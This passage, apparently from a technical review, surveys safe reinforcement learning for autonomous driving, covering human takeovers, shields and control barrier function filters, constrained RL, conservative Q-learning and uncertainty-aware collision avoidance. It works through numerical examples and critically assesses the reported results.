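Supervisors also have to guess what the car will do next. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, draw the predicted path on the screen so the human can see a second in advance whether the car is heading for a collision. Each time the human takes over, their method, PPL, also trains the agent on the next four predicted positions, assuming the human would prefer the same correction there. Extending the correction to positions further ahead made the results worse, because a correction that suits the current moment may be wrong half a second later.

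In 10,000 simulated steps, PPL needed 2,900 steps of human driving and produced an agent that completed 76% of its test drives. PVP needed 4,900 and reached 46%. ThriftyDAgger, in which the agent requests help, needed 3,200 and reached 45%, so requests can also save human effort. PPL has not yet been tested on a real vehicle. The version of its path predictor designed for real driving treats all other road users as stationary, so a path could look clear just as a pedestrian steps into it.

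The human could do even less and just end the episode when the car gets into trouble, instead of demonstrating anything. Kendall and colleagues found in their simulator that ending episodes cautiously also led to a better policy. But Li, Peng and Zhou object that nobody can stop and reset the real world instantly. On Wayve's private road, the driver could return the car to the lane centre in 10 seconds, but on a busy road the driver would first have to steer out of trouble. That takes as much effort as a demonstration, so the agent may as well learn from it.

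Even if each intervention ends the episode, a second program can learn to recognise the situations in which the human stepped in. It can then block the agent's dangerous actions itself, which leaves the human less to do. But someone has to supervise the agent through its worst driving to collect those examples, and the program may miss kinds of danger that didn't come up then.

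## Third view: let it learn behind a program that blocks unsafe actions

A safety filter is a program that checks each action before the car carries it out and replaces any that may be unsafe. It can do this without first learning from human corrections if its designers give it a model of how vehicles move and a rule about what must never happen. The agent can still choose badly or at random without its unsafe choices reaching the steering or brakes. Supporters of this view conclude that the agent can explore without collisions from the first step, when its policy is at its worst, and that nobody has to react in time to prevent them.

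The filter can only be as good as its model. Designers have to decide in advance what other cars might do, how hard the agent's own car can brake and how far ahead to look.

### Three ways to check an action

Suppose the agent's car is doing 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 40 metres behind a car doing 12. Both can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. The agent is exploring and picks "accelerate".

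In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build a filter, called a shield, before training starts. Designers write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the gap is always greater than zero", and supply a simplified model of the surroundings. A computer then treats driving as a game in which the surroundings move and the agent responds. It finds every situation from which the agent can keep obeying the rule forever, whatever the surroundings do within the model. The shield allows only actions certain to lead to another such situation.

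This makes the shield act well before a crash is close. Suppose the slower car keeps its speed in the shield's model, and the agent chooses once a second whether to accelerate, hold its speed or brake. At a closing speed of 8 metres per second, full braking uses up 4 metres of the gap before the speeds match. Holding speed for another second uses up 8 metres first, so the shield has to forbid "hold" once the gap is down to 12 metres. It has to forbid "accelerate" at about 15 metres, assuming the car gains 2 metres per second over that second. At 40 metres, the shield allows all three actions.

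With set-based prediction, the filter computes every place that other road users could lawfully reach, instead of assuming that the slower car keeps its speed. It permits only plans that avoid all of those places and end in a safe state, such as standing still. In the example, the slower car could brake to a stop within 9 metres. If the agent holds its speed for a second and then brakes fully, it stops after 45 metres, so it needs a gap of more than 36 metres. The filter allows this plan because the gap is 40 metres. It rejects "accelerate", because a second of acceleration followed by full braking would need a gap of about 42 metres.

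Because the braking that the filter checks ends in a safe state, the car has a safe option when the filter blocks the agent's action. If the slower car keeps its speed, the gap a second later is 32 metres, and the filter no longer allows the agent to hold its speed. The car can then carry out the braking that the filter has already checked.

A control barrier function is a formula, h, that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the limit. The filter allows an action only if

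$$h(\text{next}) \ge \rho \cdot h(\text{now}), \qquad 0 \le \rho < 1$$

Let h be the gap minus a minimum of 10 metres, so that h is now 30, and let ρ be 0.8 with one check a second. After the next second h must be at least 24, so the gap may shrink by no more than 6 metres. At the present closing speed it would shrink by 8, so the car has to start braking. If the agent always uses its full allowance, the approach goes like this:

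| Time | h | Gap | Most the gap may shrink in the next second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30 m | 40 m | 6.0 m |
| 1 second | 24 m | 34 m | 4.8 m |
| 2 seconds | 19.2 m | 29.2 m | 3.8 m |
| 5 seconds | 9.8 m | 19.8 m | 2.0 m |
| 10 seconds | 3.2 m | 13.2 m | 0.6 m |

The car approaches more and more slowly and never passes the 10-metre limit. A lower ρ would let it approach faster, and with ρ at 0 it could use up all 30 metres in one second.

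This simple h works only at moderate speeds. If the car were closing at 25 metres per second, the gap would shrink by 21 metres in the next second even under full braking, and no available action would satisfy the rule. A better h would also account for speed and braking distance. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, note that a suitable barrier function is often hard to find, especially when obstacles move, and that barrier functions usually rule out many safe states. However, barrier functions can guarantee safety indefinitely if the surroundings stand still.

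### What happens to a blocked action

A filter can give the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace a forbidden choice. If the replacement is very different from the agent's choice, the car may never finish its task. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore pick the permitted action closest to that choice. In the running example, an agent that chose to accelerate would get the gentlest braking that passes the check rather than an emergency stop. With a shield, the agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one.

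Designers also have to decide what the agent learns from an action the shield blocked. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss penalizing the blocked action or giving it the reward that the replacement earned. Under the second rule, the agent has no reason to avoid unsafe actions, since the shield always replaces them with safe ones. A penalty discourages unsafe actions but may not eliminate them, so the shield has to stay on after training under either rule.

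Alshiekh and colleagues argue that designers who can build the filter may still be unable to write a program that drives well, because safety rules can be much simpler than good driving. A short rule can forbid hitting walls, but a policy that is quick, smooth and suited to its passengers is hard to write by hand. They concede that needing a model is their method's main drawback, but argue that it is unavoidable because without one there is no way to know which actions to forbid.

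Their own driving test was a toy problem in which a car seen from above had to circle a block clockwise without touching the walls. The computer built the shield in two seconds. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded agent never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing when the experiment ended. Nothing else moved in the simulation, so the shield didn't have to predict what other road users would do.

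### Changing lanes under a supervisor

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) objected in *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning* that earlier filters, including the one in the Ford highway system, handled only simple traffic that did not interact with the agent. Their filter, a "safety supervisor", predicts whether a nearby human driver is about to change lanes.

The prediction comes from regret theory, which describes how people choose between risky options. A driver stuck behind a slow car can change lanes and risk a collision, or wait and lose time. The model compares the time until the next car in the other lane would arrive with the time the driver considers enough for a comfortable lane change. It then distorts the resulting probability, because people don't weigh probabilities at their actual values.

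Chen and colleagues fitted the model to one person in a driving simulator, who needed about 3.5 seconds for a safe lane change. If a car 10 metres behind is closing at 5 metres per second, it arrives in 2 seconds, so the estimated chance of a safe lane change is 2 ÷ 3.5, or 57%. The fitted formula turns that into a weight of about 8%, so this driver would wait.

After predicting the other driver's decision, the supervisor projects both cars' paths 0.7 seconds ahead. If they come too close, it replaces a lane change with staying in lane, and speeding up with slowing down. It also stores the blocked action in the agent's memory with the penalty for a collision, so the agent learns from the penalty even though no collision took place.

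Chen and colleagues trained one agent with the supervisor and one without, for 1,500 epochs each. Each epoch was one drive along a 400-metre, two-lane road in CARLA with two other cars. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 5% over the first 1,000 epochs. The unsupervised agent collided in 129 epochs, or 8.6%, though elsewhere the paper gives the figure as about 14.5%. The supervised agent had no collisions.

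The supervised agent earned much more reward than the unsupervised one over the first 200 epochs, because no crash cut its drives short. By epoch 800, both earned about the same. Chen and colleagues argue that this similar final reward is to be expected, because the best policy should lie among the safe actions. The argument holds as long as the supervisor blocks only dangerous actions. A very cautious supervisor might also keep the agent out of the small gaps that drivers have to accept in heavy traffic.

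The result is good evidence that a filter can keep even random driving free of collisions when its predictions are right. In this experiment the predictions were almost certain to be right, because the simulated drivers made their decisions with the same model that the supervisor used to predict them. The model matched only 83% of the real person's decisions, even though Chen and colleagues had fitted it to those same decisions. The agent also drove the same 400 metres from the same starting positions each time. It covered 600 kilometres in total, and an average US driver covers several hundred times as much between police-reported crashes.

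### Filters in denser and less predictable traffic

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* has harder tests, with more cars and some that cut in without warning. Its filter computes a safe distance, which is the gap the car needs to avoid a crash if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. It does this for the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in the agent's own lane and the next one. A table lists the permitted actions for each of the 16 combinations of safe and unsafe gaps. For example, if only the gap ahead is too short, the agent may slow down or change lanes.

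The method uses up to 11 Q-networks. The main network chooses among all four actions (faster, slower, keep speed, change lanes), and the others choose from shorter lists. If the table blocks the main network's choice, the system uses a network whose list leaves out that action, and repeats this process until it finds a permitted action.

The plain DQN described earlier crashed in almost every training episode. Four other agents in the same study had some form of protection:

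| Share of training episodes without a collision | Two-lane road | Merging | Exiting | Two-lane road, cars cut in | Merging, cars cut in | Exiting, cars cut in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program takes over | 91.4% | 94.2% | 81.9% | 46.9% | 0% | 91.8% |
| Filter picks best-rated safe action | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 75.5% | 36.4% | 19.9% |
| Same filter, adapted to ramps and extra lanes | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 98.9% | 93.8% | 83.4% |
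| Up to 11 networks with safety table | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In ordinary traffic, all three filters came close to zero collisions. When other cars cut in, the simplest filter failed in a quarter to four fifths of its episodes. It still checked every action, but a car that suddenly cuts in can make a gap unsafe before the agent acts. Design details also mattered a great deal. When the researchers removed the part of the 11-network system that adapts its rules to different road layouts, every training episode on the two-lane road with cars cutting in had a collision.

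The perfect training scores in the last row are hard to reconcile with the later tests. In tests with cars cutting in, the same system completed only 92.7% to 95.4% of episodes without a collision, and on a road with more lanes it collided in 13.4% of episodes. Agents usually crash less in tests than in training, so either the test traffic was harder or the training scores are too high.

The table also shows that if all four gaps are too short, the filter permits only keeping the present speed. That may be the least bad choice, but it isn't safe. The filter also read the positions of other vehicles directly from the simulator, so it was never tested with a sensor that missed a car.

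Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, could not eliminate collisions even in tests. Their agent has to join a busy motorway within a 70-metre merging zone. Twice a second it picks a manoeuvre, such as accelerating or changing lanes. A safety filter then uses a motion planner to predict the car's positions over the next five steps and compares them with the predicted positions of the surrounding traffic. If this predicts a collision, the filter substitutes another manoeuvre.

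The trained agent drove 400 test episodes at each of three traffic densities. It collided twice in light traffic, twice in medium traffic and apparently once in heavy traffic. Two collisions in 400 episodes is a rate of 0.005, which matches the paper's tables. The paper's discussion gives 0.05, which is ten times too high.

Li and colleagues blame the short merging zone, and point out that an earlier system reached zero collisions only with carefully tuned settings. One remedy they suggest hints at another cause: adding collision constraints to the planner that turns a chosen manoeuvre into steering and acceleration. Without these constraints, the filter can approve a lane change that the planner then carries out in a way that leads to a crash.

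It is unclear whether the filter reduced collisions in these tests. A version without it, which limited risk only through its training objective, had the same collision rate as the full method at all three traffic densities. But each set of tests had only one or two collisions, too few to rank the two versions. In medium traffic, the filter cut the average safety cost from 0.13 to 0.02, and this cost also counts risky situations that don't end in a crash. Li and colleagues also report that the full method had the lowest crash ratio during training.

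### Zero collisions in 2,000 scenarios

Kochdumper and colleagues tested set-based prediction on CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenarios for testing motion planners. They trained an agent to drive a simulated BMW 320i without a filter, then ran it through 2,000 scenarios with and without the filter. The filter checked plans 0.8 seconds ahead and made a new plan every 0.4 seconds.

The agent collided in 10 scenarios without the filter and in none with it. With the filter, it also reached its goal slightly more often, in 1,925 scenarios instead of 1,907. In one scenario, the unfiltered agent changed lanes too early and hit a truck, while the filtered agent waited a little, then changed lanes and reached its goal. The calculation took 0.043 seconds on average, which is fast enough for a moving car.

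This shows that a car can still make progress under a strict filter. But the filter was protecting a trained agent that already avoided collisions in 99.5% of scenarios, so the result is weak evidence about an agent in its first hour of training, which would run into the filter's limits constantly. Zero collisions in 2,000 scenarios is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%, or one in 670. And the prediction covers only what other drivers may legally do.

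The same paper does include one experiment with the filter on during training, although the agent flew a simulated drone. The drone had to follow a path that ran partly through a forbidden zone. The filtered agent never entered the zone in training and finished learning after about 400,000 steps. An agent that instead lost reward for entering the zone needed 2 million steps and still entered it after training.

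Kochdumper and colleagues also tested the filter on a model car half a metre long, with a top speed of 0.5 metres per second. They first recorded how far the car's movements differed from what their equations predicted, and designed the filter to allow for those errors. Without the filter, an agent trained in simulation drove the car into an obstacle, but with the filter on, the same agent steered round it and reached its goal.

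### SOAR-Flow: learning on a real vehicle behind a filter

*Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an agent learned on a real vehicle with a filter as its protection, which none of these earlier experiments did. Several of the researchers had previously trained a car on campus roads under a human guardian. Their new method, SOAR-Flow, replaces the guardian with a filter based on barrier functions. It starts from a policy that has already learned from recorded driving, so the experiment doesn't test whether a filter could contain an agent that steers at random.

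The policy controls the steering indirectly. In the simulated version, it picks a target point up to 10 metres ahead and 3.7 metres to either side. A motion planner works out how the vehicle would drive there, and the filter checks the barrier condition at every step of that predicted path. The path must also end in a region where a backup controller could keep the vehicle safe. If the target fails these checks, the filter looks for another, such as one that leads round an obstacle. The vehicle carries out only the first moment of the plan before the check starts again.

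SOAR-Flow is designed to make the agent need the filter less. When the filter replaces a target, the system stores both the original and the replacement. The reward counts towards the replacement, since that is what the vehicle did, and the policy learns to choose something closer to it next time. A second network predicts how often the filter will have to step in later:

$$P = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,\iota_0 + \gamma\,\iota_1 + \gamma^2\iota_2 + \dots]$$

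Here ι is 1 at a step where the filter makes a correction and 0 otherwise, so P is 0 if the filter never corrects the agent and 1 if it always does. An agent that enters a bend too fast may need no correction at that moment but several corrections a second later, and P penalises the early mistake. As predicted corrections become rarer, the system gives less weight to imitating them, so the policy can learn better manoeuvres than the filter's.

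SOAR-Flow also protects what the agent already knows. Learning from new experience can make a good initial policy worse, for instance because the agent overestimates the value of actions it has hardly tried. The method lowers these estimates, but eases off once an estimate falls below the return that the vehicle achieved from the same situation.

The researchers first trained the method in MetaDrive for a million steps, with five random seeds. These are some of the agents they compared:

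| Agent | Safety cost in training | Steps that the filter corrected after training | Safe test drives, barrier filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | – | 3.33% | 70% |
| Value estimates only | 18.22 | 37.11% | 42% |
| Gaussian-DSAC | 0.85 | 2.68% | 96% |
| SOAR-Flow without learning from corrections | 2.26 | 4.98% | 86% |
| SOAR-Flow without predicting corrections | 1.32 | 1.98% | 92% |
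| SOAR-Flow | 0.18 | 0.72% | 100% |

All of these agents seem to have trained behind the same filter, so the difference between 0.18 and 18.22 doesn't show the benefit of having one. The "value estimates only" agent differs in how it learned. Its policy became worse than the one it started from, and after training the filter still had to correct more than a third of the agent's steps.

In this comparison, the filter let some violations through, far more of them with the agent that needed constant correction. A perfect filter would have blocked them all, however badly the agent drove. So the quality of the agent matters even with a filter, which weakens the claim that a filter makes bad choices harmless.

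The unit of this cost is also unclear. An average of five whole-number counts would be a multiple of 0.2, so 0.18 can't be the average number of collisions per run. If it is an average per episode, the total over a million steps would be much larger. The unfiltered SAC agent in the earlier MetaDrive comparison had a total of 7,940 over the same number of steps, but it started from scratch, and the counting methods may differ between the two studies.

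The researchers also tried the method on a real driverless ground vehicle. A human first drove it past obstacles 24 times, 12 on each side. The agent then practised two tasks with the filter running. In one, something blocked one of the two demonstrated routes. In the other, the vehicle had to drive a figure of eight around two obstacles. Afterwards the researchers froze the policy and tested it on a new course, a right-angled bend with two obstacles.

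| Driver | Blocked route | Figure of eight | Unseen bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed safety controller, no learning | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Imitation only | 85% | 65% | 55% |
| Gaussian-DSAC | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| SOAR-Flow | 100% | 100% | 95% |

The table gives the share of drives that reached the end without a collision or other violation. The three learned policies drove these tests with the barrier filter off, though the motion planner still steered. When the filter was on, it corrected 0.68% of SOAR-Flow's steps on the blocked route, or about one step every 15 seconds at ten steps per second. SOAR-Flow drove the figure of eight faster than the fixed controller (15.4 seconds against 16.7) and kept slightly further from the obstacles.

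SOAR-Flow is the most direct evidence for this view, because the agent improved on a real vehicle while a program blocked unsafe actions. But each percentage comes from only 20 drives, so 95% against 85% on the bend means 19 successes against 17, a difference that could easily be chance. Nothing on the course moved except the vehicle. The paper also doesn't report how many collisions occurred during training on the vehicle, which would help show whether the program prevented them.

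### What the guarantee requires

SOAR-Flow comes with a proof, but the proof has conditions. The vehicle must start in a safe state, the filter must always be able to find a permitted plan, and the real vehicle must never depart from the model by more than a fixed amount per step. If that amount is ε, then after t steps

$$h_t \ge \rho^t h_0 - \frac{1-\rho^t}{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon$$

With no model error, h never falls below zero. With an error of ε per check, h could eventually fall to −ε/(1−ρ) in the worst case. In the slower-car example, where ρ was 0.8, an error of half a metre per check could eventually bring h down to −2.5. The gap would then be 7.5 metres instead of the intended 10, which is still safe. An error of 3 metres per check could bring h down to −15, and the cars would collide. Designers can allow for errors by adding a margin, but only if they know how large the errors get.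 The proof also covers only the moments when the filter checks, not the time between checks.

Finding a permitted plan can be the harder condition to meet. If another car cuts in 5 metres ahead, h drops at once from a safe value to −5. With ρ at 0.8, h must recover to −4 by the next check, one second later, so the gap has to grow by a metre. If the agent's car is closing on the other one at 8 metres per second, as in the running example, the gap will shrink by 4 metres in that time even under full braking, so no action satisfies the rule.

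The fixed safety controller faced none of these surprises on the unseen bend. It checked its plans against barrier conditions, it didn't explore, and the obstacles stood still. It still failed in 3 of its 20 drives, and in at least one of them it got past the first obstacle and hit the second. Li and colleagues conclude that the vehicle has to leave enough room at one obstacle to avoid the next. The barrier conditions were supposed to ensure that. Either the controller ran out of permitted plans or the vehicle strayed further from its model than the margin allowed.

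## Fourth view: start from a competent driver and limit risk

A safety filter rarely has to intervene if the agent rarely proposes dangerous actions. Supporters of a fourth approach attribute the worst early collisions to starting the agent with random settings. They would start with a policy that can already drive and let it change only while its risk stays below a limit.

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the starting policy matters on a simulated highway. The task was to reach the rightmost lane through medium traffic. An untrained agent with random settings crashed in 75% of test episodes. A "teacher" agent that had learned basic driving in a simpler simulation crashed in 1%, although it had never practised the new task.

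### Where the starting policy comes from

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded driving. RAD learned to drive this way before it began trial and error. The recordings already exist, so this stage causes no new collisions. But the copy is never exact, and each small error takes the car further from the situations in the recordings. The policy then has fewer relevant examples to draw on and makes larger errors.

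Offline RL also learns only from recordings, but it attaches a reward to each recorded action and uses these rewards to estimate returns. In principle, it can therefore learn to drive like the better of two recorded drivers, or combine the good parts of different drives. In the MetaDrive comparison, however, neither the offline RL agent (CQL) nor the imitation agent (BC) became a competent driver from its recordings, about 83 minutes of driving at ten steps per second.

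A rule-based program can also guide the agent from the start, even if it drives imperfectly. Han and Yilmaz (2022), in *Learning to Drive Using Sparse Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, took theirs from CARLA's built-in autopilot. It gives a command only about every 5 metres, and its rules cover pedestrians, other vehicles and traffic lights. Their system, SIRL, blends the expert's steering and throttle with the agent's:

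$$\mu = \frac{\mu_a\,\sigma_e^2 + \mu_e\,\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Here $\mu_a$ and $\mu_e$ are the mean commands of the agent and the expert, and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_e$ are the spreads around them. The agent consists of three SAC policies, so its spread is wide when they disagree. Suppose the expert's steering command is 0 (straight ahead) with a spread of 0.1, and the agent's is 0.5 with a spread of 0.4. The car steers at 0.03, very close to the expert's command. Once the agent's spread has narrowed to 0.1, the same two commands give 0.25, halfway between them.

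Han and Yilmaz compared SIRL with three other agents in their first training episode:

| Agent | Collisions | Route completed | Red lights run | Outside its lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRL | 4 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Residual RL | 1 | 4.9% | 0 | 2.3% |
| SAC | 2 | 2.7% | 1 | 32% |
| KL-regularised RL | 1 | 2.4% | 0 | 22% |

SIRL had the most collisions because it drove the whole route, while the others failed within the first 5%. If the others had kept colliding at the same rate over the full route, they would have had roughly 20 to 75 collisions, though one or two collisions in a single episode are too few for a reliable estimate.

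Two of the weaker agents also had help. Residual RL adds a learned correction to a conventional controller, and KL-regularised RL trains the agent to stay close to the expert. SIRL probably started better partly because it gives the agent little weight while its policies disagree. In residual RL, an untrained correction could spoil a good command, and in KL-regularised RL, the agent hasn't yet learned to resemble the expert in its first episode.

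Four collisions on one route would still be intolerable in traffic. SIRL's reward penalised straying from the planned position or heading, but didn't penalise collisions directly. The paper gives no collision count for the expert driving alone, so the expert's rules may have caused some of the four. It also gives no count for later episodes, so readers can't tell whether SIRL learned to avoid these collisions.

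### How a good start is lost

A policy that has learned to drive well from recordings can get worse when it begins to learn from its own driving, usually because its value estimates are wrong for actions that the recordings don't contain. If the recorded drivers never pulled out in front of a lorry, the network's estimate of the return from doing so isn't based on any examples of it.

Q-learning makes this worse because it picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose there are twelve possible actions. The network correctly estimates that the recorded one is worth 50, and the other eleven are worth only 20 each. If its estimates for those eleven are typically off by 20 in either direction, the highest of them will average about 52. The agent will then often choose a bad action because the network has overestimated it. The update rule also passes the overestimate back to the estimates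 for earlier situations. Nothing corrects the error during offline training, and once the agent is driving, trying the action exposes it.

The SOAR-Flow variant that learned only from value estimates fell below its starting policy in this way, even behind a filter. Huang and colleagues' results suggest a similar loss of safety. One of their comparison agents started from a policy trained on the simpler task, apparently the teacher's policy, and then trained on the new task. In medium traffic, its average safety cost ended at 0.84, compared with 0.25 for the teacher. It crashed in 3% of test episodes, against the teacher's 1%, and drove faster, at 20.5 metres per second against 18.8. Huang and colleagues blame the mismatch between the two tasks. The new reward also favoured speed, so the agent may have given up some safety to earn more reward, which better value estimates alone wouldn't prevent.

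Conservative value learning deliberately lowers the estimates for actions that the data don't support. CQL, short for conservative Q-learning, adds a term to the error that training tries to reduce:

$$\text{loss} = \text{usual error} + \kappa\,[\,Q(s,a_{\text{policy}}) - Q(s,a_{\text{recorded}})\,]$$

Training now lowers the estimate for the action the policy selects and raises the estimate for the recorded action. If the two actions are the same, the extra terms cancel. The constant κ sets how strongly the method penalizes unrecorded actions.

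This protects the agent while it learns from recordings, but it can cause a problem when the agent starts to drive. Suppose the policy's true return is 50, but conservative training has pushed its estimate down to 10. The agent then tries a poor action, gets a return of 20, and rates that action twice as high as its usual driving. It may drive badly for some time before its estimates recover.

Calibrated value learning limits how far the estimates are lowered. A method called Cal-QL replaces the first estimate in the brackets with the larger of that estimate and the return that the recorded driver obtained from the same situation. If that driver earned 45, the method stops pushing the estimate down once it falls below 45, so an action that earns 20 no longer looks attractive. SOAR-Flow uses a similar limit.

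Both methods discourage the agent from taking actions that the recordings don't contain, but they can't identify which of those actions are dangerous. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023) raise another objection in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. A cautious policy may avoid unfamiliar situations, but on a public road another driver can force the car into a situation that its data never covered.

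Huang and colleagues' method, SRATRL, keeps the teacher available after training starts. The student drives until its safety cost passes a threshold, and the teacher then drives for the rest of the episode. The threshold rises when the student needs few takeovers. After 500,000 steps, the student crashed in 1% of tests in medium traffic, the same rate as the teacher, but drove faster and had less than half the teacher's safety cost. In tests with recorded motorway traffic, where the other cars couldn't react to it, the student crashed in 9% of episodes.

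### A limit on average cost

In constrained RL, the agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected return that also keeps the expected safety cost within a limit d:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

In a common version, the agent maximises R − λC, where λ is a multiplier that sets how much reward each unit of cost takes away. After each batch of driving, the algorithm adjusts it:

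$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{C} - d))$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the average cost in the batch and η is a step size. While the average is above the limit, λ rises and the penalty for collisions increases; λ falls when the average is below the limit.

The algorithm therefore needs violations before it reacts to them. Suppose the limit is 0.1 collisions per drive, λ starts at 0 and η is 10. The agent begins with the 75% crash rate of Huang and colleagues' untrained student and then improves steadily:

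| Batch of 100 drives | Collisions | Allowed by the limit | λ after the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 60 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 45 | 10 | 15 |
| 4 | 30 | 10 | 17 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 18 |

The algorithm works as intended and the agent ends up within the limit, but by then it has had 240 collisions, when the limit would allow only 60 over 600 drives. Huang and colleagues note that constrained training doesn't necessarily prevent individual dangerous actions during early exploration. In their experiment, two agents with a multiplier but no teacher crashed in 5% to 9% of test episodes after 500,000 training steps.

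A competent start avoids most of those 240 collisions, but it makes a tight limit especially important. An agent that crashes once in 100 drives is well below the limit of 0.1, so λ stays at 0. If collisions count only towards the cost, its collision rate can rise tenfold before the algorithm penalises it.

Even an agent that always meets its limit can crash, because the limit applies to the average. A limit of d = 0.01 allows 100 collisions in 10,000 drives, and all of them could be serious unless the designers give worse collisions a higher cost. To match the US rate of one police-reported crash per 301,000 miles, d would have to be about 0.00003 for ten-mile drives. Almost every batch of 100 drives would then contain no crash and leave λ at 0. A single crash would put the batch's average at about 300 times the limit, but λ would rise only after the crash had happened.

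Designers can get earlier warnings by counting risky situations as well as collisions. Huang and colleagues assign a cost when the gap to another vehicle is less than the distance the car covers in 1.2 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the cost begins at 24 metres and reaches 0.5 at 12 metres. The multiplier can then rise before a collision, although a headway rule doesn't cover a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.

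### Learned risk estimates

An agent can also use a prediction of how soon its driving will lead to a violation, meaning a collision or a departure from the road. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) tested this with five constrained RL algorithms in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*. After each simulated drive, the system labels every moment with the number of steps left until the next violation. A separate network learns to predict that number, and the agent receives the prediction along with its usual sensor readings. The agent can then learn to be careful when the network predicts a violation within a few steps, without treating every situation as dangerous.

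The researchers trained the agents on 5,000 scenes recorded by Waymo and, separately, on 5,000 from nuPlan. They replayed the scenes in MetaDrive, with other cars that could react, and tested on 1,000 new scenes from each source. A collision or departure from the road cost 2 points, so these are average costs per scene:

| Algorithm | Waymo, without prediction | Waymo, with prediction | nuPlan, without prediction | nuPlan, with prediction |
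|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 | 1.52 | 3.26 | 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 | 1.54 | 1.57 | 1.15 |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 | 1.22 | 2.49 | 5.17 |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 | 1.60 | 1.56 | 3.52 |
| P3O | 1.96 | 1.25 | 3.24 | 2.75 |

The prediction lowered the cost for four of the five algorithms on the Waymo scenes. On nuPlan, it lowered the cost for three but more than doubled it for the other two. The recorded expert's cost was 0.16 on the Waymo scenes and 0.07 on nuPlan, and all ten trained agents were far more dangerous on both. The agents had no human driving to copy, so the experiment tests the risk estimate but not the competent start.

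*CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024), from the US self-driving company Nuro, combines the two. An imitation model, sometimes with help from a rule-based planner, proposes several paths for the next few seconds, and the agent chooses among them rather than generating its own steering commands. This rules out most of the senseless actions that a random policy would take.

The system uses learned estimates of each path's reward and risk. It discards every path whose risk is above a threshold, and a task policy chooses from the rest. If every path is too risky, a recovery policy that has learned to keep risk as low as possible takes over until a safe path is available again. Because the threshold applies to each decision, a long run of safe driving doesn't permit a dangerous action, as it could under a limit on average risk.

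In tests on Waymax, CIMRL collided in 16.8% of scenes. The imitation model alone collided in 41.3%, partly because small heading errors built up and shifted its goals. But plain SAC, which didn't choose among the imitation model's paths, collided in 18.0%, so most of the improvement over imitation may come from RL itself. CIMRL also left the road more often than the imitation model, in 21.7% of scenes compared with 14.2%.

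Choosing among sensible paths should help most early in training, but the paper doesn't report collisions during training. The risk network also starts with no experience of risk. Booher and colleagues note that initial estimates are often random without pretraining, and they set the starting values carefully to keep training stable. Until the network has learned from simulated collisions, the threshold may let dangerous paths through or reject safe ones.

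Nuro did this training in simulation and then ran the finished policy on public roads. Booher and colleagues describe the car creeping forward at a junction where the cross traffic didn't have to stop, and getting through a T-junction without blocking it. They don't report the distance driven or the number of takeovers or collisions. CIMRL is evidence that a policy trained with a risk threshold can drive a real car, but it doesn't test whether the threshold would keep a car safe while it was still learning on the road.

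### Slowing down when uncertain

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, accept that a robot may have to collide while it learns, and try to make the early collisions gentle. Their robot learns to predict the probability of a collision from a camera image and a planned series of movements. Several networks, each trained on a different random sample of the robot's experience, make the prediction. They tend to agree in familiar places and disagree in new ones. The robot adds their disagreement to the predicted danger:

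$$\tilde{P} = L(m + \lambda_u s), \qquad \text{collision cost} \propto \tilde{P}\,v^2$$

Here m is the networks' average score, s is the spread between their scores, v is the speed, and L converts a score into a probability. The setting $\lambda_u$ determines how much weight the robot gives to disagreement between the networks.

Suppose the average score is −3 and $\lambda_u$ is 1. If the networks agree perfectly, the estimated probability of a collision is about 5%. If the spread is 2, the estimate rises to 27%. To keep the same collision cost, a robot that would have driven at 10 metres per second then has to slow to about 4, so it slows down in unfamiliar places without an explicit rule.

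In simulated flights with a small drone, this method reduced the speed of collisions during training. Adding a fixed amount of pessimism everywhere worked less well, because small amounts didn't make the drone safer and a large amount made it safer but much too cautious. The networks' disagreement evidently contained some information about where the danger was.

Kahn and colleagues also trained a one-tenth-scale model car, without human demonstrations, for about 15 minutes of driving per run. The car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than a version that ignored uncertainty. Both versions finished almost 70% of their final drives without a collision. The reduction is small and comes from two runs of each version, so it could easily be due to chance.

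Kahn and colleagues warn that their method depends on good estimates of uncertainty. If the networks all make the same wrong prediction, the robot will drive into danger at full speed. Driving slowly also gives less protection on a road than in a laboratory. A full-size car can pin a person against a wall at walking pace, and a car that suddenly slows on a motorway may cause a crash behind it.

### Acting only when better than a baseline

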